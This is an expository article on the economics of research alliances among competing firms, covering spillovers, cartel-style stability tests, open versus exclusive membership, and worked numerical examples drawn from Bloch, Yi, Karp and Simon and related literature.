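# Stability and Membership of Research Alliances among Competing Firms

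## Research alliances and what makes their membership stable

A research alliance is a group of firms that share research, or decide together how much of it to do, while still competing to sell their products. In early 1993 the United States had three such groups, each developing its own system for high-definition television: Zenith with AT&T, General Instruments with MIT, and a third that included NBC and Philips. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, urged them to combine, and that year they formed the "Grand Alliance". Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, finds the regulator's push noteworthy because firms left to themselves often stop short of an alliance of every firm in the industry, which economists call the *grand coalition*. An *outsider* is a firm in the industry that does not belong to the alliance.

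Rival firms can share research results, share costs, or set their research budgets jointly to maximize their combined profit. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, modelled firms that agree to share both the costs and the results of a project before they begin it. Firms can do one of these things without the others. For example, Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, studied partners who share research but do not maximize joint profits.

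Firms in a research alliance still sell separately. Competition authorities tend to view joint research favorably because it often benefits consumers, whereas firms that jointly set prices or output are running a cartel. Models of research alliances therefore usually assume that each member sets its own output or price and keeps its own sales revenue. This makes membership a hard choice, because the research a firm shares with its partner may make that partner a stronger competitor.

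### The order of moves, and a market with two firms

The usual model has three steps. Firms first form alliances. Each alliance, and each firm outside one, then chooses how much research to do, which lowers the cost of making the product. Finally, all the firms compete in the market. Economists solve the model backwards. They work out what every firm would earn in the market at any given set of costs, then how much research firms would choose to do knowing that, and then which alliances they would form knowing both. Some models leave out the middle step, such as the one in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998), where simply belonging to a larger association lowers a firm's costs.

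Most of this literature models the last step as *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose quantities and the market then sets the price. Suppose that firms A and B make the same product at a cost of $30 a unit, and that the price in dollars equals 120 minus the number of units they sell between them. If B sells 30 units, A does best by also selling 30, which makes the price $60 and A's profit $900. Selling 31 would lower the price to $59 and A's profit to $899, and selling 29 would also earn A $899. The same is true for B, so neither firm has a reason to change its quantity. This outcome is called the Cournot equilibrium.

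Now suppose A's research lowers A's cost by $9 a unit but leaves B's unchanged. A expands to 36 units, B cuts back to 27, and the price falls to $57. Before subtracting the cost of the research, A earns $1,296 and B earns $729, which is $171 less than B earned before. If A gives B the result, each sells 33 units at $54 and earns $1,089. Both are then better off than before the research, but A is worse off than if it had kept the discovery to itself.

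Often A cannot keep all of it. A *spillover* is the part of one firm's research result that other firms get without paying for it, through leaks, departing staff or weak patents. Katz and Ordover (1990) point out that such free use makes the private incentive to invest too low. Models usually express the spillover as a share between 0 and 1, and in this market the share makes a great deal of difference to B:

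| Share of A's $9 saving that reaches B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $57.00 | $1,296 | $729 |
| 1/3 | $56.00 | $1,225 | $841 |
| 1/2 | $55.50 | $1,190 | $900 |
| 2/3 | $55.00 | $1,156 | $961 |
| 1 | $54.00 | $1,089 | $1,089 |

B earned $900 before A's research, so it loses when less than half the saving reaches it and gains when more than half does. The same threshold holds in any two-firm Cournot market with linear demand and constant unit costs, as long as both firms keep selling. B's sales change by (2*s* − 1)/3 times A's saving, where *s* is the spillover.

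The table also explains a well-known result that Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published in 1988 and that IPdigIT's *R&D cooperation or competition* (2010) summarises for a general reader. Firms that choose their research spending together do more research than competing firms when spillovers are large, and less when spillovers are small. A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects its rival. Partners who care about their combined profit count that effect, which is a benefit in the lower rows of the table and a harm in the upper ones.

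When an alliance forms or grows, firms outside it are in B's position. Their resulting gain or loss is the *outside effect*, which economists call an "externality". Whether it is positive or negative depends heavily on how much of the research leaks to outsiders. *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser 2008), a literature review for a project on shared Earth-observation data, describes two common assumptions about this leakage. Either members share everything with each other and only a fraction reaches outsiders, or outsiders receive as large a share as members do. According to Eyckmans and Finus (2009), the direction of the outside effect is the most important feature of such models. In these models, firms tend to free-ride when the effect is positive, which leads to small alliances, and tend to join when it is negative, which leads to large ones.

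### A test borrowed from cartels

The standard test of whether an alliance will last comes from a paper about price-fixing, *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). It considers an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The others take that price as given and sell as much as they like, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had concluded from this kind of advantage that everyone will encourage the promoter of such a scheme, but nobody will want to take part.

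d'Aspremont and colleagues replied that the argument leaves something out. When a member walks away, the cartel shrinks and the price drops, so the leaver does not get the profit that outsiders were earning before. It gets the lower profit that outsiders earn beside a smaller cartel. This gives two conditions. An alliance has *internal stability* if no member would gain by leaving, counting the damage that its own departure does. It has *external stability* if no outsider would gain by joining, counting the improvement that its own arrival brings. A stable alliance passes both.

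Their paper includes an example in which *n* firms face a total demand of *n*(1 − *p*) at price *p*, and producing *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2. With four firms, these assumptions give the following profits (multiplied by 1,000):

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 127 | 129 |
| 2 | 133 | 142 |
| 3 | 145 | 169 |
| 4 | 167 | – |

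In a cartel of three, each member earns 145 and would earn 142 if it left, so it stays, even though the one outsider earns 169. The outsider would earn 167 if it joined, so it stays out. A cartel of two is unstable because an outsider would gain by joining (145 against 142), and a cartel of four is unstable because a member would gain by leaving (169 against 167). Three is therefore the only stable size. The paper reports that this remains true however many firms the industry has beyond four, so in a large industry the stable cartel includes only a small fraction of the firms.

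A stable size always exists when the number of firms is finite. If firms join one at a time, starting from a single member, the process stops when the next firm declines or no outsiders remain. No member then wants to leave, because each had just found joining worthwhile when it joined. The result fails with an infinite number of tiny firms. Members stay because of the effect their own exit would have, but when firms are tiny, no single exit moves the price, so every member would rather be outside.

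The test also applies to research alliances if the profits in the table come from the three-step model. A firm's departure then causes a loss of research, or of access to a shared pool of it, instead of a fall in price. The test has the same weakness here, because it considers firms leaving only one at a time. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2013) repeats an old complaint that it ignores groups of members who might do better by leaving together.

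### Who may join, and what happens when someone leaves

The alliances described so far have *open membership*, which means any firm that wants to join may do so. Under *exclusive membership*, a firm may join only if the existing members agree. Under *unanimity*, the alliance exists only while every firm in the original agreement takes part.

Currarini and Marini credit Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz, writing in 1983, with precise versions of the exclusive and unanimity rules. Each firm names the set of partners it wants. Suppose A, B and C all name the group ABC, and then C changes its mind and names only itself. Under exclusive membership A and B still have matching lists, so they stay together. Under unanimity the group they named no longer exists, and all three end up alone. For open membership the firms name a meeting place instead of a list of partners, and C can join A and B simply by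 turning up where they are. (The labels vary. What Yi calls the "Coalition Unanimity" rule requires every prospective member to accept before an alliance forms, and closes it to outsiders afterwards. In the terms used here that is a form of exclusive membership.)

The effect of the dissolution rule is easy to see in an output cartel, the case that Currarini and Marini analyse. If four firms in the $120 market from earlier, all with costs of $30, restrict output together, each earns about $506. If one leaves and the other three stay united, the leaver earns $900. If the other three split up, it earns $324, less than if it had stayed. The threat to split up is believable because the three would earn $324 each apart and only $300 each together. Research partners may have more to lose by splitting up, so a firm thinking of leaving could reasonably doubt that they would do it.

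Under exclusive membership, an alliance can last without external stability, because its members can refuse outsiders who want to join. For this case, Heumesser describes a different condition, from 1995 work by Joanna Poyago-Theotoky, in which the alliance stops growing when one more member would lower the existing members' profit. Poyago-Theotoky called such an alliance "entry-blocking".

These rules became a field of study in their own right largely in the 1990s. Earlier work on cartels had mostly looked at a single group facing a fringe of separate firms. In *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, Bloch (1995) let firms sort themselves into any number of cost-cutting associations before competing. Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996) set out a general bargaining procedure in which one firm proposes an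 alliance, the firms it names answer in turn, and any firm that refuses makes the next proposal. Yi extended Bloch's analysis to more general demand and costs and compared the outcome with open membership. Bloch and Yi each contributed a survey chapter to *The Endogenous Formation of Economic Coalitions*, a volume edited by Carraro (2003).

### Best for society, best for members, and likely to last

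Firms will not necessarily form an alliance just because it would be beneficial. Members of the four-firm cartel would earn 167 each, more than in any smaller cartel, yet it still breaks up. Its customers would prefer no cartel.

Customers usually benefit when competing firms share research. When A shares its discovery with B, the price is at its lowest and the two firms' combined profit rises from $2,025 to $2,178. Sharing is therefore better for both society and the industry, but A doesn't want to share because it would lose $207, while B would gain $360. B could make sharing worthwhile for both firms by paying A an amount between those two figures.

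Such payments do not always sustain the grand coalition, in which all firms in the industry form one alliance. In Yi's model, where a larger alliance always gives its members lower costs, the grand coalition is best for consumers and for society. Yet Yi gives an example in which the industry's total profit is highest when some firms are left out, because sharing with everyone lowers the price too much. Letting the remaining firms in then creates no surplus to compensate those who lose from it.

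The largest alliance is also not always best for society. Yi's model takes each firm's knowledge as given, so it leaves out the decision to invest in more. Once firms also choose their research budgets together, the 1988 result applies, and partners with small spillovers may agree to do less research. Katz concludes that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when, among other things, rivalry in the product market is weak and research would have leaked anyway.

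An alliance can fall short of the whole industry for two opposite reasons. When outsiders receive much of the benefit anyway, firms refuse to join. This free-riding is why *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi 1998, later published with Hyukseung Shin) rarely finds the grand coalition of all firms in equilibrium. When members keep the benefit to themselves, outsiders want to join but members refuse to admit them, which is why the associations in Bloch's model end up unequal in size and inefficient. A regulator who mistakes one situation for the other could make things worse. Forcing an alliance to open its membership helps firms that members have shut out, but Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, found that an agreement that benefits outsiders is easier to sustain with exclusive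 membership than with open membership.

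## Shared benefits that outsiders receive anyway, and the incentive to stay out

Some research raises the profits of a whole industry no matter which firm pays for it. If one manufacturer proves that a widely used material is safe and publishes the evidence, every firm that uses the material gains. (Published AI safety research may work the same way, as a later section discusses.) When an alliance does more of this research, outsiders benefit as well as members, but only the members pay for it. A firm may therefore do best by free-riding, staying out while its rivals join.

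### Six firms and a shared benefit

Suppose an industry has six identical firms, and each unit of research by any firm adds $1 million to each firm's profit. A firm that does *q* units of research pays *q*²/2 million dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. The example leaves out competition in the product market, so no firm loses when its rivals gain.

A firm on its own counts only its own benefit. It does one unit, because any research beyond that would cost more than the firm gets back. An alliance of *s* firms counts the benefit to all its members, which is *s* million dollars a unit, so each member does *s* units. The members together then do *s*² units, and the outsiders do 6 − *s*. Every firm gains the industry total and pays for its own research. A member therefore earns *s*²/2 + 6 − *s*, and an outsider earns *s*² + 6 − *s* − 1/2. In millions of dollars, this gives:

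| Firms in the alliance (*s*) | Total research (units) | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no alliance) | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | – |

Members earn more as the alliance grows, but outsiders earn more still. With all six firms inside, each earns 18. If one leaves, it cuts its research from six units to one, and the other five each cut theirs from six units to five. Total research falls from 36 to 26, which lowers the leaver's benefit by 10, but the leaver saves 17.5 in research costs, so its profit rises to 25.5.

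An alliance of five has the same problem, because a member earns 13.5 and would earn 17.5 by leaving the other four. In an alliance of four, a member earns 10 and would earn 11.5 outside. In an alliance of three, a member earns 7.5 and would earn exactly 7.5 outside, so it has no reason to leave. Three is therefore the largest stable alliance. (An alliance of two also passes the test, since a third firm would gain nothing by joining. Economists often assume that a firm with nothing to gain or lose joins, which leaves three as the only stable size.)

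A larger industry does not support a larger alliance. With *n* firms instead of six, a firm that becomes the alliance's *s*-th member, instead of staying outside, gains

[*s*²/2 + *n* − *s*] − [(*s* − 1)² + *n* − (*s* − 1) − 1/2] = (*s* − 1)(3 − *s*)/2.

The number of firms in the industry cancels out. The gain from joining is 1/2 for the second member, zero for the third and negative for every later one. The stable alliance therefore has three members whether the industry has six firms or a hundred. It achieves 32% of the increase in combined profit that full cooperation would bring in an industry of six firms, 12% in one of ten and about 0.1% in one of a hundred.

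Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett concluded that agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. In a 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett used payoffs of the same form as in the six-firm example and showed that at most three countries would stay in a treaty.

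### Why the limit is so low, and when it fails

*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) explains the limit by splitting the decision to join into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its research to the existing members' level while they change nothing. This never benefits the newcomer, because it was already doing the amount of research that was best for it. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their research a little further to account for the extra member, which does benefit the newcomer.

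For the sixth firm in the example, the first step raises its research from one unit to five, which costs 12 and brings back 4, a loss of 8. In the second step, all six firms go from five units to six, which costs the sixth firm 5.5 and brings it 6, a gain of 0.5. The gain from the second step is 0.5 at every size of alliance, but the loss from the first step grows with each new member. It is zero for the second member, 0.5 for the third, 2 for the fourth and 4.5 for the fifth, so it exceeds the gain from the fourth member on.

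Karp and Simon prove that the limit of three firms holds for many other cost functions. It holds whenever each unit of research brings the same benefit, the first bit of research is worth doing for a firm on its own, and the cost of one more unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. If the last condition fails, the stable alliance can be of any size.

Larger alliances are also possible when no firm would do any research alone. Suppose each firm can do at most one unit of research, which costs it $5.5 million and still brings every firm $1 million. Five partners would together gain only $5 million from a unit, so they would do none. Six partners would gain $6 million, so each would do one unit and earn a net $0.5 million. If one left, the other five would stop and everyone would earn nothing. The grand coalition is therefore stable, but its members gain very little from it.

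Now suppose the unit costs only $1.5 million. Full cooperation would be worth $4.5 million to each firm, nine times as much as before. But two partners are now enough to make research worthwhile, so a third firm does better by staying out, and the stable alliance has two members. Karp and Simon show that with other cost functions that economists regard as reasonable, a large alliance can be stable even when the gains are large. Researchers on environmental agreements had generally concluded from examples like these that large alliances form only when there is little to gain from them.

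### Agreeing to dissolve if anyone leaves

Under a unanimity rule, the other five firms would split up if one of the six left, and the leaver would earn 5.5 instead of 25.5. Since it earns 18 by staying, it would stay. The same would be true in an industry of any size.

However, the other five would not want to carry out the threat. If they stay together after one firm leaves, they earn 13.5 each, but if they split up they earn 5.5. They would each give up 8 to punish a firm that had already gone. A firm that is thinking of leaving can work this out, so the rule will not deter it unless something forces the others to dissolve the alliance. A contract could require it, but the five could sign a new one the next day. (They might not stay together for long, because each could then earn 17.5 by leaving too. "What keeps members in over time" considers members who are far-sighted enough to expect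 this.)

Some treaties have a rule of this kind. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of Barrett's 1995 FAO report, describes a 1911 treaty in which four governments banned the hunting of fur seals at sea. If one broke the ban and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice to end the treaty. Several agreements on controlling desert locusts lapse if fewer than three members remain, although at least one allows the last two to continue if they choose. Barrett finds such threats to end an agreement believable because a country gains little from controlling locusts if its neighbours do not. In the six-firm example, by contrast, each unit of research by the remaining five firms is worth just as much after the sixth leaves.

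### Several alliances in one industry

The analysis so far has assumed that only one alliance can form. But if three firms have formed an alliance, the three outsiders, who earn 11.5 each, could form another. The industry would then do 18 units of research, and each of the six firms would earn 13.5. No firm would gain by leaving its alliance to act alone. Every firm would earn more than with a single alliance of three, but less than the 18 it would earn in the grand coalition.

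In the version of their paper published in 2000, Yi and Shin study industries that can divide into several alliances like this. In their model, identical firms sell in a Cournot market, and the members of each alliance choose their research budgets to maximize their combined profit. As Heumesser explains, Yi and Shin assume that a firm's results reach its partners and outsiders at the same rate, so joining an alliance gives a firm no better access to results. The firm benefits because its partners do more research, and in return it must do more itself.

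In the basic linear market, the analysis applies when the spillover is above one half. Members of a large alliance then do more research than members of a small one, but earn less. When firms gather into fewer and larger alliances, total research rises, and so do the profits of firms not involved in the change. The grand coalition, a single alliance of all the firms, is best for customers and gives the firms their highest combined profit.

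Yi and Shin compare exclusive with open membership. A member can leave to work alone under either rule. With six firms and complete spillovers, the largest alliance that no member would leave to work alone has four firms. Their theorems then imply that the firms can settle into alliances of four and two under exclusive membership, but into two alliances of three under open membership.

The payoffs from the six-firm example help to explain the difference. With alliances of four and two, the industry does 20 units of research. Each member of the four earns 12, and each member of the pair earns 18. If a member of the four moved to the pair, its profit would rise to 13.5, but the profit of the two firms already there would fall from 18 to 13.5. They would refuse the newcomer if they could. Under open membership they cannot, so the industry ends up with two alliances of three, and total research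 falls to 18. (In this simple example a member of the four could also earn 13.5 by working alone, so the alliance of four would break up under either rule. In Yi and Shin's market, leaving to work alone does not pay, so it survives.)

An alliance that can turn firms away therefore leads to more research in this setting. In Yi and Shin's simulations of the linear market, customers also do better under exclusive membership. Two opposing effects make a general proof difficult.

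Open membership can also leave an industry with no stable arrangement. Heumesser gives Yi and Shin's example of five firms in alliances of three and two. A member of the three gains by leaving to work alone, which leaves two pairs and a single firm. A member of one pair then gains by joining the other, which creates a group of three and two single firms. When those two firms form a pair, the industry returns to its original arrangement. Yi and Shin avoid such cycles by also requiring that, if the largest alliance has at least two more members than the smallest, one of the largest alliance's members gains by moving to a smaller alliance. Heumesser notes, however, that this condition does not fit easily with the paper's other assumptions about the linear market.

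The simulations cover industries of up to nine firms and spillovers of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With five or more firms, the grand coalition is never an equilibrium under either rule. Larger alliances become stable as the spillover rises, because there is more to gain from cooperating, but none of them includes every firm. A firm that leaves the grand coalition still receives the others' results and can do less research itself. Allowing firms to move jointly does not remove this incentive to leave. In the example with six firms, all of them would gain by merging two alliances of three into one, but each would then want to leave.

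Yi and Shin conclude that governments could improve matters by subsidizing alliances that do basic research with high spillovers, because a subsidy would encourage more firms to join. In the six-firm example, a firm gains $7.5 million by leaving the grand coalition, so paying each member that amount would be just enough to keep all six in. This would cost the government $45 million and, compared with a single alliance of three, would raise the firms' combined profit, excluding the subsidy, from $57 million to $108 million. The payment would have to depend on membership, since a grant that outsiders could also claim would not change the decision to join. It would also have to be larger in a larger industry, reaching $31.5 million per member with ten firms.

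### How much must reach outsiders

Yi's papers appear to disagree about whether research alliances help outsiders. *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997) lists them among the groups that harm outsiders, while the paper with Shin treats them as helping outsiders. The difference comes from how much of the benefit outsiders receive. Alliances harm outsiders when members pool complementary knowledge and outsiders receive none of it, as in Yi's 1998 model of joint ventures, because the members' costs fall and outsiders lose sales to them. In Yi and Shin's model, more than half of every result reaches outsiders, and partners receive no larger share than outsiders.

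In a Cournot market with linear demand, if a result reaches partners and outsiders at the same rate, extra research helps other firms when that rate is above one half, as in the two-firm market of the previous section. The requirement is much stricter if members share everything with each other. Extra research by an alliance of *s* firms then helps an outsider only if more than *s*/(*s* + 1) of the cost saving reaches it, because the outsider faces *s* rivals whose costs have fallen by the full amount. Heumesser reports this threshold from Poyago-Theotoky's 1995 model. For an alliance of three, the outsider must receive more than 75% of the saving, and for an alliance of five, more than 83%. Outsiders may also lose before the alliance does any new research, since members' costs fall as soon as they start sharing what they already know.

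As the previous section explained, partners who set their budgets jointly do less research when little leaks out. Yi (1998) points out that this helps outsiders in the same way as a cartel's cut in output does, and gives them a similar reason to stay out. Yi therefore expects free-riding to prevent a grand coalition whenever firms form alliances to coordinate their investment. By this reasoning, a low spillover makes firms want to join an alliance that shares results privately, but not necessarily one that only coordinates budgets.

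Predictions about alliance size also depend on how economists define stability. Hauenschild and Sander (2008), in *Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare*, found that the size of a stable alliance varies significantly with the type and amount of spillover, the way the firms organize their cooperation, and the stability test. In the six-firm table, the largest stable alliance has three firms if members may leave and outsiders may refuse to join. Poyago-Theotoky's "entry-blocking" test considers only the existing members' profits. It predicts an alliance of six because those profits keep rising as the alliance grows, from 5.5 to 18.

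The published models differ in the same way. When spillovers are complete, Poyago-Theotoky's test yields a grand coalition, but Yi and Shin's simulations rule one out for five or more firms. Poyago-Theotoky's test makes most sense when outsiders are eager to join, because it does not check whether they would accept an invitation.

Hauenschild and Sander also found that the alliance that is best for society is rarely stable, which gives governments a reason to intervene. But they warn that policymakers would need a lot of information to choose well, and could easily make things worse.

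## Benefits kept among members, and the incentive to shut rivals out

When an alliance keeps its results private, a new member brings something useful but also becomes a stronger competitor. Bloch's 1995 model shows where the existing members draw the line. Each firm's unit cost falls by a fixed amount *m* for every firm in its association, including itself, and outsiders get no benefit. Members pool what they already know, so joining costs nothing. All the firms then sell identical products in a Cournot market with linear demand. (The next section looks at products that compete less closely.)

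Firms form associations through the proposal procedure in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*. Once formed, an association can neither admit new members nor break up, and the remaining firms bargain among themselves. The founders of the first association therefore have to consider what the firms they leave out will do.

### Why five firms refuse the sixth

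Let *A* be the highest price any customer would pay minus the firms' base cost, which is their unit cost before any savings. In an industry of six firms, each firm's output is one-seventh of

*A* + *m*(7*a* − *S*),

where *a* is the size of the firm's own association and *S* is the sum of the squared sizes of all the associations. The 7*a* comes from the firm's own saving. The *S* comes from the savings of all six firms together, since each of the *a* firms in an association saves *a* times *m*. Profit is the square of output, so a firm with a higher figure on this measure also earns more.

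Suppose at first that outsiders remain on their own. When an association admits its *k*-th member, each existing member saves another *m*, which adds 7*m* to its figure. But total savings in the industry rise by 2(*k* − 1)*m*, because the *k* − 1 existing members each save another *m* and the newcomer saves another (*k* − 1)*m*. The net change for an existing member is 7*m* − 2(*k* − 1)*m* = (9 − 2*k*)*m*. This is positive when the second, third or fourth member joins, but it is −*m* when the fifth joins and −3*m* when the sixth does. The members would therefore like to stop at four, where each has a figure of *A* + 10*m*.

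However, the two firms left outside would then form a pair, which raises their own figure from *A* − 11*m* to *A* − 6*m* and lowers that of the four to *A* + 8*m*. The four do better by taking in a fifth firm, which leaves the sixth without a partner. The founders' full set of choices is:

| Size of the first association | What the other firms then form | Figure for a member of the first association |
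|---|---|---|
| 1 | a group of four and a single firm | *A* − 11*m* |
| 2 | a group of four | *A* − 6*m* |
| 3 | a group of three | *A* + 3*m* |
| 4 | a pair | *A* + 8*m* |
| 5 | a single firm | *A* + 9*m* |
| 6 | – | *A* + 6*m* |

Five is the best size. The sixth firm has a figure of *A* − 19*m* and would have *A* + 6*m* if it joined, so it wants to join. The five members refuse because each of them would fall from *A* + 9*m* to *A* + 6*m*.

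The same reasoning works for *n* firms. If the first association has *a* members and the others form a second one, a member of the first has a figure of

*A* + *m*[(*n* + 1)*a* − *a*² − (*n* − *a*)²].

The slope of this expression in *a* is *m*(3*n* + 1 − 4*a*), so it peaks at *a* = (3*n* + 1)/4. The best size is the nearest whole number. For six firms the formula gives 4.75, so the best size is five. For seven it gives 5.5, so associations of five and six are equally good for their members. Marini (2009) explains in *Games of Coalition and Network Formation* that the industry ends up with two associations, one with about three-quarters of the firms and one with the rest.

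These calculations assume that the excluded firm can stay in business, which with six firms requires *A* to be greater than 19*m*. Yi's general condition is that *A* must exceed (*n*² − 3*n* + 1)*m*. If the condition fails, the sixth firm produces nothing and the other five share the market. Each then sells (*A* + 5*m*)/6 units, compared with (*A* + 6*m*)/7 if they admit the sixth, so excluding it is still more profitable whenever *A* is greater than *m*. The formula for the best size no longer applies, though, because a smaller association may also be able to drive its rivals out.

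### Can the sixth firm buy its way in?

Consider again the market in which the price in dollars is 120 minus the number of units sold, now with six firms. A firm on its own makes the product for $30, and each partner lowers this cost by *m*. Two values of *m* give different answers:

| | *m* = $2 | *m* = $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each of the five, with the sixth firm shut out | $229 | $304 |
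| Profit of the sixth firm when shut out | $51 | $2 |
| Profit of each firm with all six inside | $204 | $247 |
| Price with the sixth firm shut out | $37.14 | $31.43 |
| Price with all six inside | $34.29 | $25.71 |

When *m* is $2, joining is worth $153 to the sixth firm and costs the other five $126 in total, so an entry fee between these amounts would leave all six firms better off. When *m* is $4, joining is worth $245 to the sixth firm but costs the others $284, so no fee would work. In this market, once *m* exceeds about $3.16, the fall in price costs the five more than the sixth firm gains. It is therefore hardest to prevent exclusion with a fee when the shared knowledge is most valuable.

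Even where a fee could work, the members may set it high. Yi argues that members of a large venture have a strategic reason to charge newcomers more than they need to recover their own investment. Small firms complained that the fee at Sematech, a joint venture of American semiconductor manufacturers founded in 1988, discriminated against them. Each member was charged 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a firm with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

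### What open membership changes

Now suppose the five cannot refuse. If a firm leaves an association of *b* members for one that had *a* members before it arrived, its figure changes by 5(*a* + 1 − *b*)*m*. This is positive whenever the new association was at least as large as the old one, so in any industry with two or more associations, a member of the smallest can gain by moving. If all six firms are together, one that leaves to work alone loses 25*m*. The grand coalition is therefore the only stable outcome.

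Open membership is also better for society in this model. Shutting out the sixth firm lowers the combined gains of firms and customers by 5.5% when *m* is $2 and by 8.2% when *m* is $4. Yi calculates a loss of 21.5% for a four-firm industry in which the excluded firm barely survives. Exclusive membership did better in the case covered in the previous section, where outsiders received most of the benefit.

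The grand coalition can fail under open membership if firms benefit unequally. In an example based on Belleflamme's four-firm case, each partner lowers a weak firm's cost by $1 and the three strong firms' costs by $3, $5 and $6. The three strong firms form an association. Joining it would lower the weak firm's cost by $3 but its rivals' costs by $14 in total. The weak firm would sell less if it joined, so it stays out.

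### Other ways to exclude, and other kinds of benefit

Firms can also exclude rivals under rules looser than Bloch's strict bargaining rules. Marini considers eight firms that all choose their partners at the same time. If all eight are in one alliance, six can gain by leaving together, even if the other two stay allied. Under open membership this would not work, because the other two could join the new alliance. In earlier versions of the 1998 paper, Yi tried several other rules that allow exclusion and reached the same main conclusion.

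Whether members want to admit more firms also depends on how savings grow with membership. In Bloch's model, each new member adds as much to the savings as the last. Yi also considers savings that accelerate, as they might if each firm's knowledge made the others' more useful. If savings accelerate enough, the existing members want every firm to join, but the acceleration has to be very strong. For six firms, if the saving grows as a power of the number of members, doubling the membership would have to multiply the saving by about fourteen.

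If each new member adds less benefit than the last, large industries split into more associations. In Yi's example, a firm's unit cost is inversely proportional to the size of its association. In an industry of six firms, five still form an association and leave one out. An industry of eight to 36 firms forms three associations, and one of 37 to 684 firms forms four. Open membership would produce the grand coalition in all these cases.

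### When firms also choose how much research to do

Bloch and Yi treat the firms' knowledge as given. In *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, Poyago-Theotoky (1995) lets firms spend money on research whose results may leak to outsiders. The best venture for society includes every firm, but the venture that forms is usually smaller. Poyago-Theotoky concludes that governments should encourage industry-wide agreements in high-technology industries.

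The venture's members decide its size, so the kind of encouragement that would work depends on the leakage. If little leaks out, the firms they reject have good reason to join, and open membership would probably bring the venture closer to the best size. If most of the results leak out, a duty to admit others would change little, and outsiders may need a subsidy like the one in the previous section. ("Competition law on admission and exclusion" explains when the law imposes such a duty.)

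A venture might also stay small because a larger one would be harder to manage. Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak (2006), in *Coordination Costs*, add the cost of coordinating partners to a model of this type. If that cost rises with every new partner, members may refuse an applicant even when they do not want to weaken it. A regulator who saw only the refusal could easily confuse the two motives.

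A single venture may not be best. Earlier research found that prices are lower and profits higher when all the firms in an industry both share their results and set their research budgets jointly than when they do only one or neither. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, compared this arrangement with several rival ventures of the same kind. They found that splitting the single venture sometimes lowers prices, and that in those cases exactly two ventures are best.

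A simple example with eight firms shows how this can happen. Members share all their results, outsiders receive none, and the cost of research rises with the square of the amount. In a venture of *s* firms that sets budgets jointly, each member does research in proportion to *s*(9 − *s*). The factor *s* reflects the number of firms that benefit from each result, while 9 − *s* reflects that members gain less from research when more of their competitors are fellow members. If all eight firms join, there are no outsiders from whom research could win sales.

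The table compares three arrangements with an industry that does no research. The figures apply when research is so expensive that it changes sales only slightly. They are relative sizes within each column, not dollar amounts.

| Ventures | Average fall in unit cost | Change in each member's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight | 64 | +32 |
| Two of four | 80 | −120 |
| One of six and one of two | 88 | +106 in the six, −550 in the pair |

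Costs fall further with two ventures than with one, so customers pay less. But the two four-firm ventures spend so much trying to outdo each other that their members earn less than they would with no research. A single venture is therefore better for the firms and worse for customers. Tesoriere (2015), in *Competing R&D joint ventures in Cournot oligopoly with spillovers*, reaches the related conclusion that the effects of competition between research cartels depend on whose welfare is measured and on whether cooperation itself makes research more productive.

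Two competing ventures might not last under open membership. In the eight-firm example, a member of either group of four would gain by moving to the other. Each firm that then moved to the larger group would also gain, until all eight were in one venture and the price had risen. If the first venture can refuse applicants and expects the rest to combine, its best size is six, which gives customers the lowest price in the table. So Yi's finding that open membership is better for customers does not always hold once firms choose their research budgets.

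### Races and foresight

*Endogenous formation of coalitions in a model of a race* (2008) studies alliances in settings where the firm that finishes first takes most of the reward. A simple example, separate from the paper's model, shows why a race can strengthen the motive to exclude rivals. Six firms compete for one prize, which the winner keeps. A firm's chance of finishing in any given week is proportional to the number of firms in its alliance, so its chance of winning is *a*/*S*, with *a* and *S* defined as before.

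With no alliances, or with everyone in one alliance, each firm has a 16.7% chance of winning. Each member of an alliance of five has a 19.2% chance, and each member of an alliance of four has a 20% chance, even if the other two firms pair up. The first alliance therefore stops at four, one fewer than in Bloch's market. Pooling cannot raise the average chance of winning, so members gain only what outsiders lose. Open membership would again bring everyone in. Each firm's chance would return to 16.7%, but some firm would finish about six times sooner than with no alliances. If firms valued an early finish highly enough, they might admit everyone willingly.

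The founders in all these examples look ahead. Bloch's first four firms, for example, admit a fifth only because they expect the remaining two to pair up. In *Equilibrium analysis and coalition stability in R&D cooperation with spillovers*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested how much such foresight matters by comparing "myopic" firms, which consider only the immediate effect of a move, with "farsighted" firms, which also consider how others will respond. They studied both research cartels and research joint ventures.

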